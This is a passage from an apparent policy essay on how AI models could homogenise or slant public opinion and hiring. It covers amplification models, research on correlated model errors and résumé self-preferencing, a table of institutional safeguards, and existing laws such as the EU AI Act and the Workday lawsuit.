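(N − 1)·λ1·λ2 > 1

With 100 people, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough. The condition is harder to meet in a large population than it looks, because people usually give each voice less weight in a bigger group. The model also leaves out fact-checking and other sources of knowledge besides users.

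Qiu and colleagues also used a language model to simulate a group of 100 people, which ended up near one extreme on all four topics they tried. Their evidence from real users is less clear. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages across 837,989 conversations on a website that gave access to ChatGPT. Variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downward at all three of the model updates they could study. When they followed the most active users individually, only two of six measures showed a significant effect. They call the evidence early-stage. The changes in variety may also reflect people starting to use the chatbot for different things.

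AI that edits people's messages could produce a similar effect. Tsirtsis and colleagues asked nine models to improve social media posts without changing their meaning and found that the edits often shifted the opinion in a consistent direction. They then simulated a network of about 80,000 Twitter users, some of whom used AI to edit their posts. Readers moved toward the edited opinions, and the AI then edited what those readers wrote. The average opinion on abortion shifted by up to 8.9 times the effect of a single round of editing.

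The size of this amplification depends on how stubborn people are. In a simplified version of the model, it equals

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)p)

Here λ is the weight people keep on their original opinion, and p is how far each edit pulls an opinion toward the AI's own position. If p is 5% and λ is 10%, the final shift in opinion is about six times the initial shift. If λ is 50% instead, the shift is not amplified. Political opinions are often stubborn, so the higher λ seems more realistic for subjects people care about.

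Conservatives and liberals may also choose different chatbots. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) describes how models could then diverge if each developer trains on its own users' feedback, creating several separate loops instead of a single consensus. Guilbeault and colleagues give a more general reason for caution: AI now changes the culture it measures, which makes the culture's future harder to predict.

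Lock-in would not by itself be capture, because the opinion that becomes dominant may not belong to any movement. It would mainly help a movement whose ideas are already seen as common sense, and would make it harder for a newer movement to have its ideas considered, however patient it was.

### What each safeguard would catch

| Safeguard | Would catch | Would miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
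| Several suppliers | A slant in one company's model | A slant that most models share | More contracts, and staff time to settle disagreements |
| Published specifications and system prompts | Written instructions that favour one side | Slant from training | Little money, but users can learn how to evade the rules |
| Independent slant tests | A consistent lean on the subjects tested | Rare cases and subjects nobody tested | New tests for every update |
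| Logged decisions | A pattern across many real cases | Anything people do outside the system | Storage, and a risk to privacy |
| Human appointment panels | Poor choices on a shortlist | Good applicants whom software has already rejected | Many hours of reading |
| Limits on one office's power to choose the model | A sudden change imposed from above | A slant that suits every office | Slower purchases and repairs |

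Using AI models from several suppliers probably protects institutions less than they would expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In a simulated job market, 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model to select the top quarter of applicants for interviews. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had selected applicants independently.

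Combining models can reduce a fault that is strongest in one of them. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) found in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* that models prefer résumés they wrote themselves. In simulations, applicants who used the employer's model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own. The preference fell by 17% to 63% when the researchers took simple measures, either telling the model to ignore who had written a résumé or combining its vote with those of smaller models.

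Human panels need to see some of the applicants whom the software rejected. Pymetrics positions attracted about 2,400 applications on average. At five minutes each, reading them all would take 200 hours, while reading 100 randomly chosen rejections would take about eight. Panel members should also rank applicants themselves before they see the software's ranking, since people in Wilson and colleagues' experiment closely followed the software's recommendations.

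Panels can have their own political aims. In 2025 the Trump administration began asking applicants for federal jobs how they would advance the president's priorities. Unions sued over what they called a loyalty question, arguing that political leaders would review the answers (GovExec, 2025). News From The States reports that the personnel office told agencies not to use the questions as an "ideological litmus test".

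Managers could use the logs to look for disloyal staff as well as slanted drafts. Fortune's *Musk's DOGE reportedly deploys AI to monitor federal workers for anti-Trump sentiment* (2025) describes a Reuters report, based on two unnamed sources, that Elon Musk's cost-cutting team was using AI to search officials' messages for hostility to the president. The Environmental Protection Agency told Reuters it was considering AI to improve efficiency, but didn't directly say whether it was monitoring staff this way, according to Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly using AI to monitor government comms*. Independent auditors should therefore control access to the logs.

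A government that wants a slanted model can cancel most of these safeguards if it also controls the office that runs them, so limits on who chooses the model are especially important. One office that chose every model would be as convenient a target as North Carolina's textbook commission. Courts, universities and ministries that choose their own models would be harder to capture together, although a reforming government would also need longer to repair them. Independent tests are the most worthwhile of the other measures because they examine software instead of people's loyalties. West Germany's radicals decree and Turkey's purge examined loyalties, and they harmed many people who had done nothing wrong.

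### Laws already in force

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system seriously impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban might cover a chatbot that deceived voters, but probably not a model that slightly slanted a ministry's drafts.

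Tsirtsis and colleagues describe the Act as not yet in force, but the ban already is. They still make a good case that European law has a gap. The Act's rules for high-risk systems cover AI intended to influence votes, which is not the purpose of a tool for improving posts. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess risks to public debate and to give approved researchers access to data, which could at least help outsiders find a slant.

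The AI Act also classifies recruitment software as high-risk and requires checks before and after its release. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those duties to as late as December 2027. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, but the audits cover race and sex, not political outlook. US law forbids federal agencies from discriminating by political affiliation when they fill career posts. Enforcing that ban against hiring software would require testing the software for political bias.

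A California case may help decide who is responsible when software screens job applicants. Job seekers accuse Workday of discrimination by race, sex, age and disability, and more than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday told the court in November 2026 it was "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software and each configures the screening features itself. A hearing on whether applicants can sue as a group is due in March 2027, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).
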